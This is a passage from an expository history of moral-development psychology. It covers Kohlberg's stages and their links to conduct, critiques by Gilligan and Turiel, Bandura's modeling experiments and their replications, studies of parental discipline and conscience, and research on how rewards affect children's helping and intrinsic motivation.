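A behaviorist might grant all this and ask whether it affects behavior. Kohlberg had argued that children who call cheating very bad cheat as often as other children, so he needed to show that the quality of people's reasons predicts their conduct better than the strictness of their opinions does. He offered the following figures in 1971.

| Situation | Number tested | Principled reasoners | Others |
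|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-graders with a chance to cheat | 100 | 20% cheated | 75% cheated |
| College students with a chance to cheat | Not given | 11% cheated | 42% cheated |
| Undergraduates told to give electric shocks | Not given | 75% at stage 6 refused | 13% at lower stages refused |
| Berkeley students deciding whether to join a sit-in | Over 200 | About 50% at stage 5 and 80% at stage 6 joined | 10% at stages 3 and 4 and about 60% at stage 2 joined |

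The shocks were part of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter ordered people to give another volunteer what they believed were increasingly severe shocks. Milgram and Kohlberg were both new assistant professors at Yale in 1961. In *Obedience Lite*, Elms (2009) remembers choosing between them as a graduate student. He found Kohlberg's ideas "still somewhat vague" and went to work for Milgram, while his classmate Elliot Turiel joined Kohlberg.

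The differences in the table are large, but there are two reasons to treat them with caution. Kohlberg gave no number of participants for the shock experiment, so 75 percent could mean three people out of four. He also reported the results inconsistently. In *Moral Development* he wrote that half of the less advanced college students had cheated, and that 75 percent of all principled subjects, not just those at stage 6, had refused to give the shocks.

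A more serious problem is that Kohlberg's most quoted figures on conduct depend on a scoring system he later abandoned as inadequate. Under the 1983 manual, stage 5 reasoning doesn't appear until the mid-twenties, so the principled sixth-graders who resisted cheating, aged eleven or twelve, would presumably have received lower scores. The undergraduates at stage 6 would have been reclassified, because the manual no longer included that stage.

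At Berkeley, students at stage 2 joined the sit-in far more often than students at stages 3 and 4, which shows how hard it is to judge reasoning from conduct. Kohlberg replied that the stage 2 protesters had confused moral independence with doing as they pleased, and that a protest is virtuous only if the protester understands what makes it right. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment* notes that some psychologists and philosophers agree that an act's morality depends on the reasoning behind it. This view is reasonable in ethics, but it makes Kohlberg's theory harder to test, because no act can then count clearly for or against the theory.

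Elms had invited back 20 of Milgram's participants who had obeyed fully and 20 who had defied the experimenter, and given them personality tests. The two groups did not differ significantly on any standard scale of the main test, a widely used psychiatric questionnaire. Elms wasn't measuring moral reasoning, so Kohlberg could still be right, but the result is a reason to want a larger sample before believing that one trait explains the difference between 75 percent and 13 percent.

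Larger reviews have found a more modest link. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and concluded, according to Crain, that moral thought and action are related overall. He suggested that the link depends partly on how much people want to act on their judgments. In 2006, Geert Jan Stams and colleagues pooled 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents reasoned at lower stages than other young people, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

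That difference is substantial, but its cause is uncertain. A boy who steals may adopt reasons that excuse stealing. Intelligence could also explain part of the link, since Kohlberg reported that it was associated with both advanced judgment and honest behavior.

### Villages, women and the missing top stage

Researchers found that many adults in cities around the world reached stage 4, but they rarely found anyone beyond stage 3 in isolated villages. Critics such as the anthropologist Richard Shweder accused Kohlberg of treating the ideals of educated Westerners as moral maturity. Kohlberg and Mordecai Nisan replied that care and mutual trust work well where everybody knows everybody else, so village life gives people little reason to think about legal systems. This explanation is plausible, but it makes stage 4 look more like an adaptation to cities than a moral advance.

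In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies in 27 countries and found the lower stages almost everywhere, in the expected order, but no stage 5 in traditional villages. He also found principled arguments about community and solidarity that the scoring manual did not adequately cover. In 2007, John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries and again found that the early stages were widespread.

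Kohlberg's original sample contained no girls. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with him, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that women more often reason about care for particular people, and that his scoring would place such reasoning at stage 3. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review found that most studies reported no sex difference in stage. A 2000 meta-analysis by Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde found that women appealed slightly more to care, by 0.28 standard deviations, and men slightly more to justice, by 0.19. Women don't score much lower than men, but Gilligan's objection that the stages undervalue care still applies to Kohlberg's definition of morality.

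Kohlberg had doubts about the top of his scale as early as 1968, when he was unsure whether people pass through stage 5 on the way to stage 6 or whether the two are alternative kinds of maturity. Vitz, in *Critiques of Kohlberg's Model of Moral Development*, notes that most people stop below stage 6. Kohlberg could answer that a rare achievement may still be the end point of development, much as few people who learn arithmetic go on to prove theorems.

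The rarity of the top stages weakened Kohlberg's case against the behaviorists. The evidence for a fixed order is good for stages 1 to 4, where people appeal to punishment, favors, approval and law, but Skinner could describe all of these in terms of reinforcement. He would have had the most trouble with people who reason from universal principles, and Kohlberg had few examples of them.

By 2005, Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton were proposing to replace Kohlberg's approach with one centered on how people use moral judgments in everyday life. Gibbs (2006) called this premature, though he acknowledged that many of Kohlberg's successors also thought the original model was inadequate.

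### Rules that a teacher can cancel

Turiel, who had started out as Kohlberg's assistant, produced some of the evidence that was hardest to reconcile with Kohlberg's theory. He distinguished moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as the rule that children sit down for their snack. Kohlberg thought that people don't clearly separate morality from social convention until they reach the principled stages. Turiel suspected that small children already do, and that Kohlberg's interviews missed it because they required children to explain themselves at length.

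Turiel's method was to ask what would happen if the rule were different. In a 1980 study, Donna Weston and Turiel told children between five and eleven about schools with unusual policies. Most accepted that a school could let pupils take off their clothes, but not that it could let them hit one another. The following year, Judith Smetana reported similar results with 44 children between about two and a half and almost five. They tended to think that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, while their judgments about breaches of convention depended more on whether there was a rule.

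Kohlberg's stage 1 child thinks an act is wrong because authorities punish it, and so should have accepted the school's decision on whether hitting was allowed. The four-year-olds who condemned the obedient babysitter seem to have reasoned this way, but they may have taken the spanking as evidence that the boy had done something naughty that the story left out. A child who trusts mothers could reasonably draw that conclusion.

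These results are a problem for a conditioning theory too. Adults punish children for breaking both kinds of rule, so children should learn to see both as wrong in the same way. A learning theorist could reply that adults react differently to the two. They point to the crying victim when a child hits someone, and to the rule when he stands up during snack, so he could learn to tell them apart. Turiel started from similar facts, but he thought that children notice for themselves that hitting hurts, whatever the teacher says, and conclude that it is wrong. The two accounts differ over how a child judges hitting at a school he has never attended, where the teacher approves of it. The learning theorist has to explain why the victim's tears still matter to the child when the adult no longer disapproves.

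Other researchers have questioned whether people everywhere separate moral rules from conventions where Turiel did. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and Philadelphia about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many of the poorer participants thought such acts would be wrong in any country, even though they could not identify a victim. In 2007, Daniel Kelly and colleagues found that adults judged some harmful acts, such as whipping a disobedient sailor, less severely if the authorities of the time had allowed them. Harm is therefore neither necessary nor always sufficient for people to treat a rule as independent of authority. Turiel's finding has held up better for the simpler cases that children meet at school. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ha Na Yoo and Smetana found that children distinguish moral rules from conventions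 in both early and middle childhood.

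## Experiments that set reinforcement and imitation against stages, 1961 to 1969

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, was among the first to try teaching children moral judgments out of their usual order. He came from the learning tradition of Kenneth Spence, one of Hull's closest collaborators, and expected that adults could shift children's judgments in any direction. But he was also collecting evidence that children learn a great deal without reinforcement, so his work weakened the behaviorists' position nearly as much as it weakened Piaget's.

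### Learning an act without performing it

In 1941 Neal Miller and John Dollard had explained imitation as a habit learned through reward, like any other. In their experiments, a model went to one of two boxes, and a child who followed got a reward. Children learned to follow, then copied new models in new situations. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) objected that the model had only shown the children where to go. He argued that a light over the right box would have worked just as well, and that the children had not learned any new behavior.

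Bandura wanted to see whether children would pick up acts they had never performed. In 1961 he, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross had nursery-school children watch an adult attack a Bobo doll, an inflatable clown that bounces back up when hit. Later, in another room with the adult gone, many of the children attacked a similar doll, copying the adult's odd blows and phrases.

In Albert Bandura's 1965 experiment, 66 children watched a film of an adult who punched a Bobo doll on the nose, hit it with a mallet, kicked it and threw balls at it, making a distinctive remark with each act. For a third of the children, the film ended with a second adult giving the attacker candy and soft drinks. Another third saw the attacker scolded and spanked, and the rest saw no consequences. Each child then spent ten minutes with a Bobo doll and other toys.

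Children who had seen the spanking copied fewer of the acts. Those who had seen the reward copied about as many as those who had seen no consequences. The experimenter then offered stickers and juice for every act a child could reproduce, and all three groups did about equally well. UTEP's *Albert Bandura* stresses this second test, though the first is better known, because it suggests that the children who saw the spanking had learned as much as the others but had held back from copying what they saw.

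Bandura therefore distinguished learning an act from performing it. He argued that a child learns by watching others and remembering what they do, and that the consequences the child expects influence whether he does what he has learned. Edward Tolman had made a similar argument about rats around 1930, after finding that they learn a maze while wandering through it without a food reward and run it well once food appears. A boy who sees his sister climb on a chair to get a forbidden truck, and then sees their mother slap her for it, may leave the truck alone for months but still know how to reach it.

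Delayed imitation was hard to fit into Skinner's scheme of a cue, a response and a reinforcer. Bandura pointed out that a child who watches an act and copies it days later makes no response and gets no reinforcer while he is learning. By the time he performs the act, the model who served as the cue has usually gone. Bandura proposed that the child stores what he saw as images and words, much as a person might remember a route as a series of left and right turns.

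He did not reject reinforcement. He thought people mostly learn from it which actions are rewarded, which gives them a reason to do those things, though it can also strengthen simple acts without their noticing. In one line of research, experimenters rewarded people for using certain kinds of words and asked them every twenty-five trials whether they had worked out what was being rewarded. People seemed to improve only once they knew. When another researcher checked more often, people showed small gains before they worked it out.

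Bandura thought automatic strengthening was a nearly hopeless way to learn anything that follows a complicated rule. In his example, the learner subtracts the number of letters in a word from 97, divides the result by 3 and multiplies by 5, so "honesty" gives 150. A creature that couldn't think would be unlikely to learn this however often it was rewarded. Judging people by their intentions is much easier, but it also depends on something the child has to work out.

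Operant theorists replied that Bandura had overlooked children's earlier reinforcement. A four-year-old has been rewarded countless times for copying people, so he may copy a stranger even without a reward, through generalized imitation. Adams (1971), in *A test of the "contiguity" and "generalized imitation" theories of social modeling*, tested this with 36 kindergartners. He gave half of them marbles for lighting the same lamp on a panel as he did, then showed all of them a televised man attacking a Bobo doll. The rewarded children copied more of the attack in free play, but the difference was no longer significant once Adams offered treats for copying. Bandura would expect this if the earlier rewards had affected only performance, not learning. However, the rewarded children were also more aggressive in ways the man had not shown them, so winning marbles may have just made them bolder.

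Cigales (1995), in *Vicarious Reinforcement is a Result of Earlier Learning*, objected to Bandura's term "vicarious reinforcement" for the effect of seeing someone else rewarded. On the operant view, the model's reward is a cue that the observer may be rewarded for the same act. In the first of two experiments, preschoolers copied choices that had earned a model rewards. In the second, they failed to copy when what they saw conflicted with their own experience. This is good evidence about when children copy, but it doesn't explain how a child learns a new sequence of blows just by watching.

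### Praise, models and broken cups

Bandura and Frederick McDonald introduced imitation into the debate about moral judgment in 1963. Using twelve pairs of stories like Piaget's tale of the broken cups, they identified 36 children who judged mostly by damage and 48 who judged mostly by intention, then tried to reverse each group's way of judging.

Some children took turns answering new stories with a woman who always gave the opposite of their usual kind of answer. The experimenter praised her, and praised the child for agreeing with her. Other children heard the woman's answers and the praise she got, but received no praise themselves. The rest had no model, and the experimenter praised them whenever they gave the opposite of their usual kind of answer. Immediately afterward, a different experimenter took each child to another room and read more stories without the woman there.

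Utech (1971) summarizes the results in *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments*. Children who had heard the woman shifted significantly toward her kind of answer, about equally in both directions, and kept giving such answers in the other room. Praising the child as well added nothing, and praise without a model had no significant effect.

This result is weak evidence against Skinner because the children initially gave few answers that could be praised. According to later critics, they started out giving the opposite kind of answer about 20 percent of the time. At that rate a child would earn praise only two or three times in a dozen stories. Skinner would have shaped the answers gradually, and he might have chosen a stronger reward than a stranger's approval. Still, the experiment suggests that reinforcement is a slow way to teach something an adult can demonstrate.

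Piaget's theory had a different problem, because it attributed these judgments to years of cooperation among equals, yet children changed them after listening to a woman they did not know. Some children who had judged by intention also went back to judging by the number of cups broken, which a theory of one-way development does not predict.

### The replications

Philip Cowan, Jonas Langer, Judith Heavenrich and Marjorie Nathanson repeated Bandura and McDonald's experiment in 1969 because they thought it had treated Piaget unfairly. They complained that Bandura and McDonald had attributed to him a sharp break between stages at about seven, when he allowed for much variation in age. They also thought many of the children were already in transition, which would make them easy to influence. So they added children with firmer views, tested some of them two weeks later, and scored the reasons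 children gave as well as which boy they called naughtier.

Cowan and his colleagues got nearly the same results as Bandura. Bandura pointed out that models had changed children's judgments in both directions, on both the immediate and the delayed test, whether measured by the children's choices or their reasons. Cowan and his colleagues argued that the procedure was too restricted to test Piaget's theory because it left out his long, flexible interviews. They also claimed that the children who judged by damage had moved further than those who judged by intention. Bandura replied that they had based this claim on a graph, with no statistical analysis to support it.

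Utech tested 168 children at two Lutheran schools in Chicago and picked 100 between the ages of six and ten, 50 who clearly judged wrongdoing by the damage done and 50 who clearly judged it by intention. Eighty of them took turns judging stories with a woman who gave the opposite kind of answer to theirs, and she explained her answers to half of these children. The other twenty heard the same stories without her. About three weeks later, Utech read all the children ten new pairs of stories. The table gives the average number of judgments by intention, out of ten, for the children who heard the woman.

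| How the child judged at first | Did the woman give reasons? | Before | With the woman | About three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By damage | No | 2.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| By damage | Yes | 1.4 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| By intention | No | 8.7 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| By intention | Yes | 8.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Children who began by judging by damage ended up giving about 4.4 more answers based on intention, while those who began by judging by intention gave about two fewer. Both groups could have shifted by more than eight answers, so the limits of the scale can't explain the difference. The twenty children who never heard the woman hardly changed, so neither practice with the stories nor the tendency of extreme scores to drift back toward the average explains the shifts well.

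The woman's reasons made a significant difference only to children moving toward intention. Those who heard her reasons went from 5.2 to 7.3 after she left, as if they had kept working on the idea. In 1968, Earl Dworkin had also found that giving reasons was the most effective technique for moving girls in the same direction. The experimenter's approval, which Utech gave in some conditions and withheld in others, made no significant difference in either direction. In his abstract, Utech calls modeling alone the most effective technique, but his figures don't support this, since the four treatments did not differ significantly when he compared them separately.

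A follower of Piaget can easily explain the lopsided result. A child who understands why intentions matter has a reason to resist an adult who judges by the number of cups broken, while a child who judges that way still has something to learn. Bandura suggested instead that parents start to reward children for considering intentions once they think the children can do it. Years of approval would then have made a child who already judged by intention less likely to follow one woman's contrary example, while the other children had no comparable history to hold them back. This is plausible, but none of these experimenters had recorded what the parents approved of.

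LeFurgy and Woloshin reported in 1968 that recordings of other children's answers could also shift a listener toward either more mature or less mature moral judgments. Piaget had expected contact with other children to help a child judge by intention, although listening to a recording involves little cooperation.

### Answers or understanding

Turiel argued that the children in Bandura's experiment had gone along with the model for approval without adopting her way of thinking. The later tests make this less likely, because a child who only wanted to please the model had no obvious reason to keep agreeing with her three weeks after she left. But Utech ran every session himself, so the children could still have been giving him the answers he seemed to want. Bandura and McDonald used a new experimenter for the final test but gave it immediately.

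The changes in children's reasons are also less convincing than they seem. In Utech's stories, as in Piaget's, the more innocent child always did more damage. A child who has heard "he broke more" several times can give that reason for every later story. He can score as having changed his whole approach to morality when he has only learned to pick whoever did more damage. A child who judges by intention also knows that damage matters, and hearing an adult count cups may have persuaded him that the question was about damage.

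If so, the children may not have noticed. When Utech went back to the classrooms and explained what he had been doing, nearly all of them said they were sure the woman had not influenced them, but his figures show that she had influenced many of the children who took turns with her. Their denials make it less likely that they were knowingly playing along, though a child might well deny her influence in front of his classmates.

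### One stage up, two up or one down

Turiel had already tried a method that gave children no answer to copy. In *An Experimental Test of the Sequentiality of Developmental Stages in the Child's Moral Judgments* (1966), he used 44 boys of about twelve and thirteen who reasoned mainly at Kohlberg's stage 2, 3 or 4. Some served as a control group. The others acted out new dilemmas, each playing someone who asks the experimenter for advice. The experimenter gave each boy arguments on both sides from a single stage, which was one above the boy's own, two above or one below. Turiel interviewed the boys again about a week later.

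Under Kohlberg's theory, arguments one stage above a boy's own should influence him most, because he has outgrown those below his stage and can't yet make much sense of those two stages above it. In Turiel's results, arguments from the next stage up did have the most influence. But the shifts were small, and with about eleven boys in each group, one or two unusual boys could have made much of the difference. William Kurtines and Esther Greif reviewed research on Kohlberg's theory in 1974 and did not think that this study or the others had established a fixed order of stages.

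Lawrence Walker ran a similar experiment in 1982 with children in the fifth to seventh grades. Unlike Turiel, he found that arguments from two stages above a child's own worked about as well as arguments from one stage above. But children who heard the two-stage arguments advanced only to the next stage, and arguments from the stage below did not move children down. Walker's results therefore support the order of the stages more than they support Turiel's idea that a child needs to hear arguments from exactly one stage up.

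Bandura could explain part of this. He held that people have to understand what they observe before they can store and use it, so a boy may fail to copy an argument that is too advanced for him. But Bandura had more trouble explaining why arguments from the stage below had so little effect, since a boy understands them easily and an adult has just presented them to him with apparent approval. He would have to attribute this to years of praise for more grown-up reasoning.

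The stage theorists had no good explanation for children who still judged wrongdoing by the number of broken cups weeks after the model had gone, unless the cup stories don't measure stages at all, which may well be true. Even three-year-olds can consider motives, so Bandura and McDonald had probably changed how much weight children gave to motive and damage, without reversing a stage. That would protect Kohlberg's stages from the finding but undermine much of Piaget's evidence from the cup stories.

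The results conflict partly because the experimenters designed their tests differently. Bandura's model always reached the same kind of verdict, so a child could change his answers without changing how he thought, whereas Turiel's experimenter argued both sides, so a boy could change only his reasons. Direct reinforcement explained the least in either kind of experiment. Praise without a model did not significantly change children's judgments, and approval added nothing to the effect of a model's example.

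### A test that could have separated them

Bandura's own distinction between learning and performance suggests a better experiment. Suppose a girl judged by intention until an adult persuaded her to judge by the number of cups broken. An experimenter could then offer her stickers for every good argument on either side, and ask which argument is best and why. If she readily explains why meaning well matters more than the number of cups, the adult changed her performance but not her understanding. A boy who has switched from counting cups to judging by intention should face an unfamiliar kind of story, such as one about a lie and an honest mistake, which he can't answer by choosing whoever broke less.

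A new adult could then argue against each child's new view, much as Piaget told children that others disagreed and asked them to defend their answers. Stage theory predicts that the boy will hold out and the girl will quickly give in. Jan Smedslund published a similar test about weight in 1961. He taught some children that a lump of clay weighs the same after its shape changes, then secretly removed a piece so that the scales seemed to show otherwise. All the children he had taught gave up the principle, but about half of those who had worked it out for themselves kept it. Later experimenters did not always find such a clear difference.

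Even if the boy resisted the model and the girl followed the model, Bandura could say that people had praised both children for considering intentions. To test this, an experimenter would have to read the same stories to their parents. If Bandura's explanation is right, a model should push children whose parents judge by damage toward damage at least as easily as toward intention. If those children still move more easily toward intention, their parents' approval is a poor explanation.

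## What discipline and rewards did to children's conduct, 1957 to the present

Robert Sears, one of the Yale psychologists who had translated Freud into Hull's terms, had already tried to find out what parents taught at home and how they enforced it. For *Patterns of Child Rearing* (1957), he worked with Eleanor Maccoby and Harry Levin to interview 379 mothers of kindergartners in suburban Boston. Each mother described how she dealt with misbehavior and what her child did after being naughty. The researchers rated a child's conscience as strong if he usually confessed or seemed miserable, and as weak if he hid what he had done or denied it.

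About 15 percent of the children whose mothers relied heavily on physical punishment had a strong conscience by this measure, compared with about 32 percent of the others. Sears also expected the threat of losing a mother's love to teach a child most when the mother was warm. Among children whose mothers were warm and often withdrew their affection, about 42 percent had a strong conscience, compared with 18 to 25 percent in the other combinations of warmth and withdrawal.

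The result for physical punishment is a problem for Mowrer's account, since more slaps should have produced more fear of misbehaving. He could reply that losing his mother's affection frightens a boy more than a slap does, and for longer. But the measure was poor, because the same mother reported both her discipline and her child's conscience. A child who expects a spanking also has a good reason to hide a broken lamp, so some of the spanked children may have felt as guilty as the others and been more careful to hide it.

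### Force, coldness and explanation

Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein thought earlier researchers had treated two very different ways of disciplining a child without force as one. In 1967 they compared three techniques. Power assertion is discipline by force, threat or loss of privileges, as when a mother snatches a toy truck from her son and cancels dessert. In love withdrawal, she turns her back or says she doesn't want to be near a boy who behaves like that. Induction means explaining how an act affects other people, as when she says, "Your sister saved up for that truck, and she'll cry if you break it."

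In a study published in 1967, Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein asked more than 400 seventh-graders in the Detroit area, as well as parents, about discipline. They measured guilt by having the children finish stories about someone who had done wrong. Teachers reported how each child reacted to being caught, and classmates named the children who were considerate. In middle-class families, children whose mothers often used induction and seldom used power assertion did better on most of the measures. Love withdrawal was seldom related to the measures, and where it was, it usually went with weaker moral development. They found few significant links for fathers or for working-class families, which is a serious limitation for a general theory of conscience.

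Their way of measuring discipline stayed in use for a long time. In a thesis at Michigan State University, Doris Ellen Weigel adapted the questionnaire, asking parents to imagine three situations and say how often they used each of 20 practices. Such answers reflect what parents believe they do, which may be kinder than what they do when they are tired.

Gene Brody and David Shaffer counted the results of such studies in 1982. Induction was associated with stronger moral development in 38 comparisons and weaker development in 6. The corresponding counts were 7 and 32 for power assertion, and 8 and 11 for love withdrawal. These counts don't show how large each association was. Elizabeth Gershoff estimated sizes for corporal punishment in a 2002 meta-analysis of 88 studies. Children who received more of it scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on moral internalization. Corporal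 punishment was also associated with much greater immediate compliance, by 1.13 standard deviations, but that average came from only five studies with very different results. Kohlberg had already granted that punishment had striking short-term effects.

Hoffman's explanation, according to *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* (2022), is that induction makes the child empathize with the victim and then feel guilty for causing the distress. Force directs his attention to himself and the parent, and also gives him an example to copy. *Themes and Theories Revisited* (2021) cites early studies in which children whose parents relied on assertive discipline were aggressive and domineering with their peers, as Bandura would have predicted.

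Neither explanation requires every raised voice to be harmful. *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental paths to a hostile mindset* (2026) notes that psychologists recognize the harm of harsh and abusive control but agree much less about the effects of milder control. Many studies have put ordinary parents, who give firm commands, warn of consequences and take toys away, on the same scale as parents who hit.

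### Difficult children and harsh parents

All these correlations could arise even if discipline had no effect. A boy who keeps grabbing the truck after three explanations may drive a patient mother to slap him, while a boy who stops after the first gives her no reason to. Slapping would then be more common in the homes of children with weak consciences.

Hoffman defended the usual interpretation in *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of parent-child interaction* (1975). He argued that parents constrain children far more than children constrain parents, so internalization, which probably grows out of complying with adults, is more likely to result from discipline than to cause it. This is a reasonable guess about which influence is stronger, but the child's behavior can still determine when parents use their greater power.

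In 1986, Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney tested the child's influence directly by having mothers play with other women's sons as well as their own. Some of the mothers had sons with serious conduct problems and some did not. Both groups were more negative and demanding with the boys who had conduct problems, including boys they had not raised. So difficult children do provoke harsher treatment, at least during a laboratory visit.

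Following children over time helps separate the influence of discipline on behavior from the influence of behavior on discipline, because researchers can test whether discipline at one age predicts a change in behavior by a later age. Christopher Ferguson pooled longitudinal studies of spanking in 2013. After he accounted for children's initial behavior, the correlation between spanking and later behavior problems was only about 0.07, equivalent to about half a percent of the variation in those problems. Martin Pinquart's 2017 meta-analysis of more than 1,400 studies found small influences in both directions, with harsh control predicting worse behavior later and bad behavior predicting harsher control. Parents and children also share genes, a complication that twin studies address.

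A small average effect is consistent with a large effect on some children and none on others. Grazyna Kochanska at the University of Iowa spent decades finding out which children were affected.

### Fearful and fearless children

Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, drew on three longitudinal studies of about 100 families each. Their evidence is better than Sears's because they mostly watched the children instead of asking the mothers. They left children alone with forbidden toys, gave them a boring chore such as tidying up, or had them play a game that nobody could win without cheating. To measure guilt, they used the mishap paradigm, in which an object rigged to break fell apart in the child's hands and the experimenter soon replaced it with a "repaired" copy.

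Children whose mothers used more power assertion showed less guilt after these mishaps and kept rules less well when alone. The link with guilt held after the researchers controlled for the children's earlier guilt, and the link with conduct held after they controlled for defiance. This makes it less likely that the links exist only because some children are more difficult than others, though statistical controls can remove only the part of that difficulty that researchers have measured.

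Some of the findings fit the conditioning theorists' account. Toddlers who were timid with strangers and new toys later felt more guilt and kept rules better. They also became more anxious while misbehaving, and this anxiety accounted statistically for part of the link between their timidity and their conduct. Mowrer and Eysenck had proposed a similar mechanism. But effortful control, the ability to hold back an impulse deliberately, predicted conduct more strongly than fearfulness did. That result is closer to Kohlberg's view that honest children are mostly good at paying attention and waiting.

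The kind of parenting that helped a child develop a conscience also depended on the child's temperament. For fearful children, gentle discipline predicted good conduct, presumably because a mild reproof made them uneasy enough to listen but not too frightened to do so. For fearless children it made little difference. Kochanska and Aksan reasoned that if a mother kept raising the pressure until a fearless child reacted, the child would probably react with anger. A secure, responsive relationship with the mother did predict conscience in these children. The pattern held when the researchers measured fearfulness by the electrical reactivity of the skin, the same kind of measure Eysenck's followers had used.

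Kochanska's evidence suggests that a child who conditions badly can still develop a conscience through a good relationship with his mother, whereas Eysenck had expected such children to have weak consciences. In one of her samples, children who had warm and cooperative relations with their mothers in the first two years tended to enjoy their mothers' company more in the third year, and children who enjoyed it more tended to keep rules better at about five. Watson had advised mothers against such warmth, telling them to shake hands with their children in the morning.

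Skinner could explain the fearless children's behavior more easily than Watson could. In Skinner's terms, a mother who is good company becomes a strong conditioned reinforcer, so her approval influences the child more. This fits the data. Kochanska also distinguished toddlers who tidy up eagerly, as though the job were their own idea, from those who do it only as long as the mother keeps prompting. The eager ones kept rules better when alone. Skinner's account doesn't obviously predict this difference, since both groups had obeyed and presumably both had been thanked for it.

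More recently, Herbert and colleagues tested whether a child's view of the parent changes the effect of power assertion. They followed 102 families in one study and examined 200 in the other. In the first, the relation between power assertion at age four and a half and conduct at ten and twelve depended on how the child saw the parent. If that is right, the effect of discipline depends on the child's view of the parent as well as on how much force the parent uses, and a theory based on the intensity of a stimulus accounts only for the force.

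### A prize for drawing

Researchers can decide which children get a reward, but not which have harsh or gentle mothers. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett picked 51 children at Stanford's nursery school who liked to draw with felt-tip pens. They promised some a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon if they drew. Others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest got nothing.

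One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play. The children who had drawn for the promised prize spent 8.6 percent of their time drawing, compared with 18.1 percent for those who had received the surprise prize and 16.7 percent for those who had received nothing.

The surprise condition isolated the effect of expecting a reward. Both groups of prizewinners had drawn and then received a certificate, so on a simple account of reinforcement they had the same history. They differed only in whether they expected the certificate while they were drawing. A defender of Skinner could reply that the promised certificate wasn't a reinforcer by his definition, because it made drawing less frequent. But then nobody can say beforehand whether a prize will reinforce anything, which is what a teacher deciding whether to offer one wants to know.

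In 1989, Richard Fabes and colleagues extended the test to helping, with children aged six to twelve. Children who had been rewarded for helping gave less help later, when no reward was offered. The effect was strongest among children whose mothers favored using rewards, so these children may have learned at home to expect them.

Older children have already had years of rewards such as gold stars, so Warneken and Tomasello studied toddlers in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). A woman at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and strained to reach it. When a child handed it back, she either gave the child a cube, saying "For this, you get a cube," thanked the child warmly, or carried on with her work. The cubes were appealing because they jingled when the child dropped them into a machine. After each child had helped five times, the woman dropped things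 nine more times and gave nothing in return. The experimenters also put a musical toy in the opposite corner, so children had to leave it to help.

| What the child got for helping at first | Children | Later trials with help | Out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cube | 12 | 53% | About 5 |
| Thanks and praise | 12 | 81% | About 7 |
| No response | 12 | 89% | 8 |

After the cubes stopped, the children who had received them helped much less than those who never had. A behaviorist would first attribute the decline to extinction, but extinction should return a child to roughly where he would have been without the reward. Disappointment could explain the gap, since only the first group had lost something they wanted. But the praised children had also lost their praise, and they helped nearly as often as the children whom the woman had ignored.

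The groups were very small, with twelve children in each. Warneken and Tomasello also excluded 18 others who clung to a parent or helped too seldom, so the result applies to toddlers who were already keen to help. They acknowledge this limit and suggest that a reward might do some good for children with little inclination to help.

They took the children's readiness to help as evidence that nobody had taught it. Skinner would have asked what had happened at home, and parents' accounts give him some support. *Happily Unhelpful* (2018) reports that parents rank praise among their children's main motives for helping and that they praise even the youngest. One mother praised her 23-month-old son for helping, though she admitted that he usually made the task no easier. A toddler who picks up a stranger's pen may already have been praised for helping a hundred times. That would explain why he helps,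 but it would not explain the effect of the cubes.

Later experiments have mostly agreed. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) extended the finding from helping to sharing in which the child gives something up, in three-year-olds. A Colombian replication with four-year-olds, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), reported that no rewarded child stopped helping in the test phase. This is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems, because only 2 of the original 36 toddlers had stopped completely, and the difference was in how often the others helped.

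Rewards work while they are on offer. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* (2021) cites an experiment by Joseph Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. A parent who promises a child a reward for sharing will therefore probably see more sharing that afternoon, and may conclude that the method works.

### The argument over the averages

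Judy Cameron and David Pierce, behaviorists at the University of Alberta, replied with *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994), a meta-analysis of 96 experiments. They found that reward did not reduce people's interest overall, and that praise increased it. The only harm they found came from expected, tangible rewards given simply for doing a task, and they called it minimal. When critics objected, Cameron and Pierce answered in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) that the damaging conditions were highly restricted and easy to avoid.

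Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan published a rival meta-analysis of 128 experiments in 1999. They objected that the earlier one had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, where rewards had no interest to undermine. In their analysis, tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.34 standard deviations. The reduction was larger in children than in college students, and praise clearly helped the students but did little for the children.

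The two camps disagreed more about which average to take than about the findings. Praise raises interest and prizes lower it, so an average over all rewards depends on how many studies of each it includes, and is of little use to anyone choosing between praise and prizes. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, pooled 142 randomized experiments and analyzed each kind of reward separately. The table shows the effect on what people did after the rewards ended.

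| Reward | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All rewards together | −0.28 |
| Any tangible reward | −0.39 |
| Reward for taking part | −0.42 |
| Reward for finishing | −0.48 |
| Reward for doing well | −0.24 |
| Unexpected reward | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Reward not tied to the task | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Positive feedback | 0.33 |

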